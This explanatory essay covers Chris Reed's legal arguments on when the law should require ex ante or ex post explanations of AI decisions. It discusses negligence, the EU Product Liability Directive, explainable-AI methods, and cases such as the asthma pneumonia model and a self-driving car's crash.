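# Chris Reed on transparency and explanation as means of holding AI to account

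## Why courts and regulators ask for explanations

Chris Reed is Professor of Electronic Commerce Law at Queen Mary University of London. For about a decade, Reed has written on who should be responsible when a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people or costs them money. Reed argues that existing law can assign responsibility for most such decisions, as long as the people who make and use the systems can explain them. They can explain how a system reached a particular decision after the event (ex post transparency), or explain how it will make decisions before anyone uses it (ex ante transparency). Reed would require ex ante explanations only in limited cases.

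Reed worked on internet law before turning to AI. According to a staff profile, Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Chris Reed*, research in which Reed took part led to the EU directives on electronic signatures and electronic commerce. Reed later criticised laws of that type. In *How to Make Bad Law*, Reed (2010) argued that lawmakers were specifying digital activities ever more precisely and might not gain the certainty they hoped for. A shorter version for the Society for Computers and Law, SCL's *How To Make Bad Law* (2010), uses the electronic signatures directive as an example. To find out whether a signature qualified, a business had to work through a checklist of 30 items. It needed a lawyer to pick out the relevant items, a technical expert to say whether the signature met them, and then the lawyer again to judge whether a court would believe the expert. Businesses found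 other ways to deal with each other. Reed preferred broad duties. To show that they could work, Reed rewrote the obligations of data users under data protection law in three short clauses, each based on what a person reasonably believes. A court can enforce a duty like that only if it can find out what people did and why.

*Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability*, a 2016 Queen Mary University of London working paper by Reed, Elizabeth J Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva, laid the groundwork for the AI argument. Reed's 2018 article on regulating AI came from the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, a Microsoft-funded group co-directed by Reed's colleague Christopher Millard, according to Millard's Queen Mary staff page. Microsoft sells AI systems, so it has a stake in how the law divides liability for them.

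### How a court decides who pays

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported body chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the statement does not bind any court, but it is a useful guide to how English judges are likely to approach the subject. They would start with contracts, which Enyo Law's summary of the statement, *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), describes as the main way companies along an AI supply chain divide the risk.

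A patient or pedestrian usually has no contract with the company that built the system, so they have to rely on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and causation.

To decide whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the court looks at the relationship between them and at what harm the defendant could have foreseen. According to Enyo Law, the developer of a narrowly targeted application will often be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) is less likely to be liable when someone further down the supply chain uses it in an unforeseeable way. The court can usually decide whether there was a duty without knowing how the system reached the disputed decision.

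To decide whether there was a breach of duty, the court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. If the complaint is about a decision, the court has to know how the defendant made it. To decide causation, the court asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the carelessness, which it cannot answer without some idea of what the decision depended on.

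Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness, so the claimant does not have to prove breach of duty. PHG Foundation's *Legal liability for machine learning in healthcare* (2024) explains that under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a company that puts a defective product into circulation can be liable for the damage, and the injured person needs neither a contract nor proof of fault. The claimant still has to show a defect and connect it with the injury. An industrial robot that swings its arm through a safety barrier is clearly defective, whatever the reason. A defect is harder to show in a scanner that misses two tumours in every hundred, if most radiologists miss more. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, and the claimant may have to show that something was wrong with how the scanner handled that particular image. According to Enyo Law, strict liability currently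 covers AI only inside physical products, so a patient misdiagnosed by a piece of hospital software has to rely on negligence.

A court can reach a verdict without an explanation. The claimant carries the burden of proof in a civil case, so the claimant generally loses if nobody can show how the harm came about. A company may therefore be safer in court if it cannot explain its system.

### The misdiagnosing doctor

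*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) starts with a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient. The error alone does not prove that the doctor fell below professional standards, because even doctors who meet them get some diagnoses wrong. The court therefore examines which information the doctor considered or ignored, and how the doctor reasoned from that information to the diagnosis. The doctor's answer is a narrative explanation, a story of what the doctor noticed, considered and chose. If the doctor mistook a tumour for an infection, the explanation may be reasonable if the patient was thirty and had a fever, and the scan looked clear, but not if the doctor never opened the scan.

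Reed and colleagues sort the court's questions into "what" questions (what happened, and what should have happened) and "why" questions (why it happened, and why nobody prevented it). These are mostly questions about how people ought to have behaved, though they sound like questions of fact. Courts have built up standards for human behaviour over many years.

When an AI system makes the diagnosis instead of a doctor, it is still easy to establish what happened if somebody kept records of the scan that went in and the diagnosis that came out. It is harder to establish what should have happened. A panel of doctors can say what the right diagnosis was, but they cannot so easily say how a competent machine would have reached it, or how often such a machine should be allowed to fail. Reed and colleagues give the example of a 2016 Tesla crash in the United States, in which the driving system apparently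 mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. No human driver ought to crash for that reason. Yet they write that, until then, Teslas driving themselves had had far fewer accidents than human drivers would have had. The comparison is rougher than they make it sound, since drivers used the system mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. A court would fault the car if it applied the human standard, but might not if it compared accident rates.

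When an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, it may be impossible to say why. A doctor might have forgotten to open the scan, or hurried because the waiting room was full, but these explanations don't apply to the system. Without an explanation, it is also hard to say why nobody prevented the error, because the people who could have tested the system differently or trained it on other data cannot tell which precaution would have mattered. A present-day language model will give the kind of explanation a doctor might give if asked, but the court would still have to find out whether it matches the process that produced the diagnosis.

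English courts can sometimes decide whether a defendant was at fault without an explanation of the AI system's decision. An AI system has no legal personality, so the defendant is always a person or a company, whose conduct the court can examine. Enyo Law lists several ways a professional might fall short, including choosing an unsuitable model and failing to test it or check its output. A hospital that bought a diagnostic program and never tested it on its own patients' scans might be in breach regardless of how the program reached its results. To prove causation, however, the patient must still show that testing would have caught this kind of error, and for that someone has to explain what kind of error it was.

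When a doctor makes the final decision on the system's advice, the court can ask the doctor the traditional questions. Reed and colleagues are confident about such cases, and call it a myth that people will automatically trust a computer over their own judgement. They cite only a 1999 conference paper for this, which is weak support. If the doctor's only explanation is that they followed the program's advice, the court still has to find out how the program reached it.

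### Rule-based systems and neural networks

Whether anyone can explain why an AI system reached a decision depends partly on how the system works. A rule-based system applies IF-THEN rules. Each case follows one path through a branching tree of rules, and an engineer can trace that path, for example from a high temperature, a raised white cell count and a shadow on one lung to a diagnosis of pneumonia. If a person wrote the rules, that person can usually say why each one is there.

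A neural network has no such path. It consists of many numerical weights, which training adjusts over a large set of examples until the outputs are right often enough. The finished network turns the pixels of a picture into probabilities. In the example that Reed and colleagues use, its output amounts to "more likely a moose than any other animal". Someone might reconstruct approximate rules from the network, but they would concern the colour value of a pixel at some position and would be useless to a judge.

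Rule-based systems can also be hard to explain. Developers of all but the simplest ones are likely to use machine learning to write the rules, for instance by combining parts of two rule sets and keeping the new sets that perform better than the originals. An engineer can still trace how the system reached a decision, but no person had a reason for choosing the rules, and there may be too many for anyone to take in. Reed and colleagues therefore call a system a black box if the person entitled to an explanation cannot understand its workings, even if another developer could.

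They quote Jenna Burrell, who in a 2016 article traced this sort of opacity to a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematics of machine learning and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Each number in the input is a dimension, so a grey-scale scan a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high is a single point in a space of a million dimensions. Training amounts to searching that space for a boundary between the healthy scans and the diseased ones. Doctors explain a diagnosis with perhaps half a dozen named factors. The boundary may not be describable in those terms, and publishing the code would not provide such a description.

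A lawyer would want reasons for a system's decisions even if the system were accurate. The statisticians Olhede and Wolfe (2018) give a good example of why in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Reed's 2018 article. They imagine a hiring program that uses the font of a CV as one of its inputs. The font might help to predict whom to hire, but it might also correlate with the applicant's gender or ethnicity, and someone who saw only the program's predictions would have great difficulty detecting this.

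### When nobody can say why

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) examines the problem in American law. Courts there infer what people intended from emails and memos, cross-examination, and general knowledge of how people behave. A black-box system leaves no comparable evidence, and because the people behind it may not have foreseen what it would do, a court can infer less about them too. Bathaee gives the example of market manipulation, where the claimant may have to prove that the defendant meant to influence the price. If a firm sets a program to make money, and the program settles on a pattern of orders that happens to move the market, the firm may never have intended that effect. Constitutional discrimination claims, which can depend on discriminatory intent, face a similar difficulty.

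Causation may be hard to prove because American courts generally hold defendants liable only for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, and people who cannot predict an AI system's solutions may not foresee the injuries that result.

Not all of this affects Reed's argument. Negligence does not require intent, so the failure of intent tests matters mainly for wrongs such as fraud and manipulation. The point about foresight is also weaker in England, if the Taskforce is right. According to Enyo Law, a developer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The maker of a diagnostic program can foresee misdiagnosis, even if it could not have foreseen a particular error. The Taskforce also considers the "but for" test flexible enough for AI, though it accepts that the reasoning between input and output may be impossible to recover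 afterwards. This brings the Taskforce closer to Bathaee than its reassuring tone suggests, because a claimant could still lose for lack of evidence even if the test can be applied to AI.

Bathaee doubts that either detailed transparency rules or strict liability would work well. The rules would burden start-ups with costs and effectively ban any type of system that nobody can make transparent. Strict liability is meant to encourage precautions, but Bathaee thinks it cannot do so when nobody can foresee the harm. That conclusion seems hasty for a system with a track record, since a company that knows its cars' accident rate can insure against the next accident without knowing why it will happen. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale instead. When a human makes the decision with a system's help, the existing tests should largely continue to work. When the system acts on its own, liability should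 depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its makers or users placed on it, and how vigilantly they monitored it. A company would then have some reason to prefer a system it can explain.

### What a regulator needs to know

A court asks what went wrong after the event, and the courts as a whole can learn slowly. Reed and colleagues expect that several hundred judgments on crashes would give a country suitable standards for autonomous vehicles, though there would be uncertainty in the meantime. A regulator deciding whether to allow the vehicles on the road must set standards before any crashes happen, and so needs to know what might go wrong. Insurers need to know this too, and the public is unlikely to welcome a car whose makers say it is very safe but cannot explain how it works.

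Explaining an AI system before it is used is much harder than explaining an accident afterwards. After an accident, an engineer has one set of inputs and one output to investigate, and can often produce some explanation, though perhaps one that only a few specialists will follow. Before the system is used, the engineer has to account for every case it might meet. A rule-based system may contain millions of paths, and a small change in the inputs can lead to a very different outcome. A neural network has no paths to list. Test results give the regulator a failure rate, but they do not show how the system will handle situations the tests left out. The regulator would like one coherent explanation that covers all the cases, but Reed and colleagues warn that it might not exist, or that nobody might be able to construct it. A regulator who requires such an explanation before an AI system can be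 used will, in many cases, have banned the system.

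## 2018: when the law should require an explanation, and when it should not

A duty to explain an AI system before anyone uses it (ex ante transparency) can keep a useful system off the market. In *How Should we Regulate AI?*, Reed (2018) proposed that the law demand this only where a system puts fundamental rights at risk, or where the public needs reassurance that the technology is safe. If the law's aim is to compensate people for wrong decisions, Reed argued, an explanation after the fact (ex post transparency) is enough.

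### The case against a general AI regulator

Reed thought it too early for a general system of AI regulation. Replacing human decisions with machine decisions creates risks that nobody can foresee, and regulators cannot write sensible rules for them. Existing law also makes particular people responsible in many areas, including medical devices, cars and loans. Reed wanted to work within that law and add new rules only where AI clearly creates a risk that it cannot handle.

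A further reason came from the history of technology law. In October 2017 Reed told a House of Lords committee on AI, according to its published transcript, that the biggest risk for the law was "rushing into regulation too early", and that laws which tried to lead society in a particular direction had tended to fail. The electronic signatures directive, with its checklist of 30 items, fits that description. The committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, also chaired the council of Reed's university, and declared this interest at the start of the session.

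The House of Lords committee agreed with Reed about a general AI law. In *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, it rejected "blanket AI-specific regulation" for the time being and left regulation to each sector's regulators. The UK Government accepted this two months later in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

### Why liability might produce explanations

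Reed told the committee that "the law will find a solution" to liability claims about AI. Courts apply the law to people and the way they use technology, so someone using the algorithm can always be held responsible. Reed argued that the threat of liability already gives users and producers a reason to provide the explanations a court needs.

Suppose a hospital relies on a program that misses a tumour. To defend itself, the hospital will want to show that relying on the program was reasonable, which is hard if nobody can say how it works. So before buying a program, a hospital will ask the supplier for an explanation or a promise to pay any damages. A supplier that can offer neither will lose sales, which gives suppliers a reason to provide explanations even if no statute requires them.

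This works only if defendants do worse by staying silent than by being candid, and with the burden of proof on the claimant, they may do better by staying silent. Judges sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. They cannot easily infer it from a missed tumour, because careful doctors miss tumours too.

Reed acknowledged one difficulty, telling the committee that if the designers were in another country, getting information from them would make litigation "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, a law professor who gave evidence at the same session, accepted that the courts would have to find a solution but replied, according to the House of Lords report, that by then "somebody will have been harmed already".

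### Who has to understand the explanation

Reed considers an explanation good enough if the person who needs it can understand it. An engineer may want the program's code, while a judge wants to know which facts led to the diagnosis. *Towards intelligent regulation of artificial intelligence* adds that the explanation must be technically feasible for the producer, and advises lawmakers to find out whether an explanation would be useful in a particular legal setting before requiring one. This is a sensible addition because a patient may need an explanation that no engineer can supply, a problem that Reed's test alone does not address.

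The Lords committee quoted Reed's distinction between ex ante and ex post transparency, but recommended something stricter. In its view, no system that could have "a substantial impact on an individual's life" should be deployed without a "full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". If deep neural networks could not meet that standard, their use for some purposes might have to be delayed. The committee also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent types of AI, even if they were less accurate.

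The difference would matter for an insurer's program that assesses claims after house fires. A wrongly refused claim could ruin a family, so the committee would have kept the program out of use until it could produce explanations for its decisions. Reed would probably have let the insurer use it anyway, because a court can examine a refusal afterwards and order the insurer to pay.

The UK Government sided more with Reed. It replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI, and that transparency was sometimes "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. The health department worried about losing diagnostic tools. It preferred partial explanations, such as how much weight a system gave to each input, or which change in the facts would have changed the result. But the government did not take up Reed's exception for fundamental rights in its reply.

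The scope of that exception depends on what counts as a fundamental right. The right to life is one, and if every system that might kill someone needs an ex ante explanation, Reed's rule is close to the committee's. If the exception is mainly about liberty, privacy and discrimination, it leaves out most medical software.

### Asthma patients and glider pilots

Reed's example of a system that needed an explanation in advance comes from American research in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the research in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random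 guessing would score 0.5. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.77.

A rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers could see this rule and delete it, but they could not find its equivalent in the neural network or tell what else the network had learned. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

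Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those asthmatics had gone to intensive care too. This is a difficulty for the University of Edinburgh experts' proposal to the Lords committee that critical AI systems be licensed by standardised tests regardless of how they work, because somebody has to know what to test for.

Reed's contrasting example is FLARM, a collision-warning device that glider pilots carry. Each unit finds its position by satellite, predicts where the glider is about to fly, and broadcasts the prediction by radio. It compares its own predicted path with those it receives and warns the pilot if a collision looks likely. Pilots don't need to know how it makes its predictions. Reed had told the committee that a lack of transparency in advance may be acceptable if the benefits to society are large and the law can compensate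 for any loss.

What happens when the system fails explains the difference better than compensation does, since a mid-air collision is at least as deadly as pneumonia. If FLARM gives no warning, the pilot is still looking out of the cockpit, as pilots did before FLARM, though a pilot who trusts the device may look out less. If the model sends an asthmatic patient home, the patient loses care they would otherwise have had.

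FLARM is also a poor analogy for a neural network. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, distinguishes systems that are opaque because a company keeps them secret from those that are opaque by nature. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and experts can help with a system that is merely complicated, but neither remedy works for a naturally opaque system. FLARM's maker keeps parts of its technology secret, but its engineers know how the device works. Pilots can therefore manage without an explanation, while an accident investigator can still get one.

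### Does an explainable system have to be less accurate?

The committee and the government both assumed that insisting on intelligible systems could mean giving up accuracy, and Reed likewise warned that ex ante transparency could limit the use of neural networks. Caruana and colleagues give reason to doubt this, at least for some decisions. They built a model that adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

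log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each function fᵢ gives the contribution of one fact, which a doctor can view as a graph. The functions fᵢⱼ do the same for selected pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. Training can give the graphs almost any shape, whereas ordinary logistic regression allows only straight lines.

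The researchers tried this on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, and on a much larger set to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They compared it with logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees and are much harder to read.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
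| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia and was practically level with the best on hospital readmissions. The researchers did not train a new neural network for the comparison, but the old one's score of 0.86 was no better. The readable model also learned the false lesson about asthma, but the doctors could see it on a graph and set asthma's contribution to zero.

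This works when each input means something by itself. A radiologist would learn nothing from a graph for the brightness of one pixel in a scan, so the health department had a point about diagnostic imaging. Lenders and benefits offices, however, mostly base their decisions on facts that fit in a table. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the UK Parliament, even lists better performance among the possible benefits of interpretability. Discrimination is also a common worry in lending and benefits, so Reed's requirement of ex ante transparency may reduce performance least where fundamental rights are most at risk.

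### Logging the inputs and running the decision again

Ex post transparency requires a way to find out afterwards what the system did. Reed told the Lords committee that people can discover the decision-making process "by testing the AI's performance in the same circumstances". The user keeps a log of the inputs, and after an accident an engineer feeds them back into the system.

For this to work, somebody has to keep the inputs, the exact version of the model, since a company may retrain it every few months, and any software that prepares the inputs, such as a program that crops and brightens a scan. Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the engineer also needs the random seed, which is the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, and the settings that control the randomness. Even then the output can differ slightly, because computers round numbers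 and a busy server may do the same sums in a different order.

An AI agent that searches the web or operates other programs is even harder to rerun. A web page it read in March may have changed by June, so the log has to include what each tool returned at the time and any hidden instructions from the developer. Hospitals and other users often rent a model over the internet and never hold a copy. If the developer retires the model after a year and a patient sues after two, the hospital's log is of little use. A duty to keep logs would therefore have to bind the developer too, probably for as long as people can bring claims. Keeping years of medical inputs also creates privacy risks.

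A perfect rerun shows only that the logged inputs lead to the disputed output. It does not prove that the log is genuine, since someone could have altered the inputs, or both the inputs and the output, so that they still match. It also does not show why the system reached that output. If a hospital sent an asthmatic patient home because the pneumonia model gave a low risk score, a rerun would just produce the same score.

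The engineer learns more by changing the inputs. If the risk score jumps when the engineer removes asthma from the patient's record, the court knows that the asthma lowered it. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know whether, and how, a particular factor affected the outcome. The test also resembles the "but for" question in negligence. But someone has to think of trying asthma, and finding the right input to change is feasible among 46 facts but much less so among a million pixels. The engineer also still needs a doctor to explain why the pattern was misleading.

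### Making the defendant prove it

The main alternative to requiring an explanation is to decide who loses if there isn't one. The EU does this in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability and expressly treats software as a product, even when it comes without a physical device.

A patient who sues the maker of a diagnostic program still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present that evidence in an easily understandable way, which is close to Reed's test. The court presumes that the program was defective if the maker refuses to disclose, if the program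 broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such a defect typically causes harm of that kind.

The most important provision for black boxes applies when the maker has disclosed its evidence but the case is still too technically complex for the patient to prove. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely. Under the directive's preamble, which mentions machine learning, the patient need not explain why the system's characteristics make the case so hard to prove. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

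This makes a claim easier in some countries than in others. English courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so a requirement to show that a defect is "likely" might not sound like much help to an English lawyer. Judges in several EU countries traditionally want to be nearly certain, so the change is larger there.

The directive also restores the incentive Reed relied on. A maker can use an explanation of its program to rebut the presumption, and may have to pay if it has none.

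But it leaves out many of the decisions people complain about. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for a refused loan or for discrimination alone. It also doesn't help a patient sue a hospital that used a sound program carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the draft apparently did not apply when a human overseer intervened between the output and the damage, which would have excluded many cases where a doctor took a program's advice. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

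### Whether waiting has paid off

England and Wales have mostly waited to address AI liability. In 2018 the Lords committee called for the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law there, to examine the issue "as soon as possible". The UK Government answered that it would engage the Commission "as appropriate". The Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law*, published in July 2025, raises the possibility of "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. It also discusses how opacity makes fault and causation harder to prove, but proposes no reforms. A year later, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident that the existing tests would be adequate.

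Some of this supports Reed, who had recommended working within existing law but allowed for new rules where the old ones clearly fell short. The EU's specific law on AI liability failed, while its revision of an existing liability law succeeded.

Waiting was supposed to produce knowledge, but knowledge about liability has been slow to come. *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws*, published in 2026, calls the literature "scattered and underdeveloped". Courts learn only from the cases that reach them, but most injury claims settle before trial, and a patient who cannot find out what went wrong may never sue.

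Pressure for a general law continues. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Hansard, 2026). Reed's warning about regulating in ignorance applies to such a bill, depending on how detailed its rules are. It applies much less to a change in the burden of proof, because lawmakers can decide who should pay for a failure nobody can explain without knowing how AI systems will fail.

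## 2021: what kind of explanation an AI system can give a court

In 2018 Reed treated an explanation as good enough if the person who needed it could understand it. This left open what an engineer could truthfully tell a judge about a neural network. In *Non-Asimov Explanations* (2021), Reed and colleagues argued that engineers would have to find better ways to explain AI systems, and that the law would have to accept unfamiliar kinds of explanation.

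When a court asks what a doctor did and why, it mostly wants to know whether the doctor behaved as a doctor should, and it expects a story in reply. Reed and colleagues call such a story an "Asimov explanation" when someone demands it of an AI system. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's popular robot stories of the 1940s, in which robots must obey three laws that sometimes conflict. When a robot behaves strangely, the human characters work out what it must have been thinking. Reed and colleagues blame such fiction for the belief that people can explain real AI systems in the same way. In their view, this was not possible in 2021 and might never be.

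They give no evidence that any lawmaker got the idea from fiction. A simpler explanation is that courts have always dealt with people, who explain themselves in stories.

### Why accident rates are not enough

An AI system's performance is the easiest thing about it to describe. A developer might show that a program recognises 95% of the faces it has seen before, or that a self-driving car has 80% fewer accidents per 10,000 kilometres than human drivers. Such figures help a regulator decide whether to allow the car on the road, and a court decide whether the company was careless to sell it. They are of little help in explaining a particular collision, because a car with an excellent record may still have hit a pedestrian through a fault that its maker should have found.

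The figures also depend on what the developer chose to count. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 accidents, two of them fatal, while self-driving cars have 20, five of them fatal. The self-driving cars have 80% fewer accidents but more than twice as many fatal ones. Reed and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that takes a detour around a building that might collapse, which scores badly on time and fuel but is more likely to complete its mission. A good score may also mean little if the test conditions were unlike those in which people will use the system.

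### What the technical methods can show

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of technical methods for showing what influenced an AI system's output. Reed and colleagues describe seven families of methods and conclude that none can provide everything a court or regulator needs.

Three of the families show which inputs mattered. Saliency methods can produce a heat map of a scan in which the most influential regions are brightest. Feature extraction does something similar for separate facts about a patient, and might show that a program's diagnoses of a disease depend on sleep and diet but not on income. Signal methods reconstruct what each layer of an image-recognition network detects. One layer might pick out a face's eyes and nose and the next its edges, which at least gives an engineer a sequence to describe. A doctor can compare a heat map with the parts of the scan they would have examined themselves,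 and a court could learn that the program had ignored the tumour. But if the program focused on the tumour, the map does not show why the program called it an infection.

Even a partial explanation can be useful in a discrimination case. Reed and colleagues imagine a program that selects drama students and learns to rely on clues to their sexual orientation. To defend itself, the college would need good evidence that such clues did not influence selection, but not a full account of the program.

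Sensitivity methods show how changing an input changes the result. For example, an engineer might remove asthma from a patient's record and run the pneumonia model again. Counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the facts would have changed the decision, are one type of sensitivity method. A regulator can also use these methods to find out whether a system is fragile, meaning that tiny changes in the input reverse its decisions. But many such results are difficult to combine into a general account of how the system works.

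The remaining three families approximate the system with something simpler: a set of IF-THEN rules in words, a mathematical model, or a smaller part of the system whose outputs resemble those of the whole. An expert can study the simpler version and describe it to a judge. A regulator who wants ex ante transparency would find this most useful, because it covers decisions the system has not made yet. But the simpler version leaves things out. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a complete explanation could replace the original system. Reed and colleagues accept that such a model is only a best guess and may work for some types of case but not others. This seriously limits its use in court, because accidents tend to happen in unusual cases, where the approximation is least reliable.

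### The pedestrian and the plastic bag

To show what XAI could offer a court, Reed and colleagues imagine a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, an example loosely based on an Uber car's crash in Arizona in March 2018. They compare an explanation of the car's behaviour with the account a human driver might give of a similar accident.

| | Self-driving car | Human driver |
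|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Sensor records of speed, light and so on | "Below the speed limit", poor light, keeping a good lookout |
| First identification | Most likely a black plastic bag (probability 0.82) | A black rubbish bag, because the pedestrian's dark coat was flapping |
| First response | Did not slow down | Did not slow down immediately |
| Later identification | Probably a person (0.91) | Realised it was a pedestrian |
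| Braking | Began after 0.27 seconds, too late | Braked hard, too late |

The car has lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and sonar, which uses sound. In the example, the system processes the lidar signals faster and uses them to identify an object's outline, while the sonar adds information about its three-dimensional shape. (Real lidar also records shape in three dimensions, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, but the argument does not depend on this.) The system combines the two estimates like this:

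P(person) = 0.6 × P(sonar) + 0.4 × P(lidar)

Reed and colleagues do not take the formula any further, but it shows that the late arrival of the sonar data cannot be the whole explanation if the system's first estimate came from the lidar alone. No probability can be greater than 1, so the sonar can contribute at most 0.6 to the total. For the total to reach 0.91, the lidar must contribute at least 0.31, which requires a lidar estimate of at least 0.31 / 0.4 = 0.775. Yet when the system gave a probability of 0.82 to a plastic bag, it can have given no more than 0.18 to a person. If the lidar estimate had stayed the same, the total could not have risen above 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.672, however clear the sonar signal was. The system must therefore also have revised its lidar estimate, and the court would want to know why that estimate was so low at first and how long it stayed low.

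The explanation does not give that time, only the 0.27 seconds between when the data began to indicate a person and when the car began to brake. Reed and colleagues do not specify a speed, but at 50 km/h the car would have travelled about 3.75 metres during that delay. Britain's Highway Code allows a human driver about 9 metres of thinking distance at roughly the same speed, so the delay is poor evidence of carelessness.

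The 0.82 is much more important. It left a chance of up to 0.18 that the object was a person, and the car did not slow down. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the trouble of preventing it, and slowing down briefly is very little trouble. The 0.18 might have included harmless things such as a cardboard box, so the claimant's lawyer should ask for the exact figure for a person, and also who decided how sure the system had to be before it could ignore an object in the road. Whether people at the company made that decision or failed to make it, a court can judge them by the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 matter less, unless the company could have found better ones by testing. Speed and light matter as they do for a human driver, who would reasonably go more slowly in the dark.

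The human driver's account includes no such figure. The driver claims that any other driver would have made the same mistake, and the court must decide whether that is true. A driver who admitted to driving on despite thinking there was a one-in-five chance that a person was there would probably lose, but nobody can recover that number from a driver's memory.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Reed and colleagues conclude that the driver's account and the AI explanation are more alike than they seem. The driver says definitely what happened but may be misremembering, and a civil court asks only whether the driver's version is more likely than not to be true. Both accounts are uncertain, though the uncertainty is explicit only in the AI explanation. They argue that the law should therefore accept explanations in terms of probability, and that insisting on systems whose future behaviour people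 could explain with certainty would lead to less capable systems.

This is mostly persuasive, but it treats two kinds of probability as one. The 0.82 was the system's estimate of what was in the road. A log can record that estimate exactly, and the court can treat it as a fact about the system. When a court finds a driver's story more likely than not, it is judging whether an account is true. In the car's case, the account open to that kind of doubt is the engineer's theory of why the outline resembled a bag, which the court should treat as expert opinion. The court should also check whether the 0.82 was reliable. If the system gave a thousand objects in testing a 0.82 probability of being plastic bags, about 820 should have been bags.

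English judges already hear probabilities from DNA experts, so accepting them from an AI system would not be a big change. Regulators would have to change more. Reed and colleagues suggest that a regulator with doubts about a car could review its failures in training as if they were real accidents, and ask for the same kind of explanation. The regulator would learn more than it could from a failure rate, without needing an account of every case the car might meet. The regulator still would not know how a car trained to recognise moose and bears would respond to an unfamiliar animal, such as a peacock. But society accepts similar uncertainty about human drivers, letting them on the road after a short test in the hope that the criminal law and insurance premiums will keep them careful.

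### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that XAI explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable when the parties have opposing interests. The maker of a hospital's diagnostic program has good reason to explain it honestly to the hospital, because both want the program to work. If a patient sues, the maker wants to win, and it can choose a convenient explanation without lying because there are usually many plausible explanations of the same decision.

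They trained a model to predict from 12 facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and applied four XAI methods to the same prediction. Age played a large role in one method's explanation, while capital gains mattered most in another's. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Chung and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender could run several methods and report whichever reasons sounded most innocent.

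Another result from Bordt and colleagues is a stronger reason not to judge an explanation by how sensible it looks. They trained one model to recognise breast cancer, which it did with 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels, so that it learned nothing useful. The explanations of the two models' decisions were hard to tell apart.

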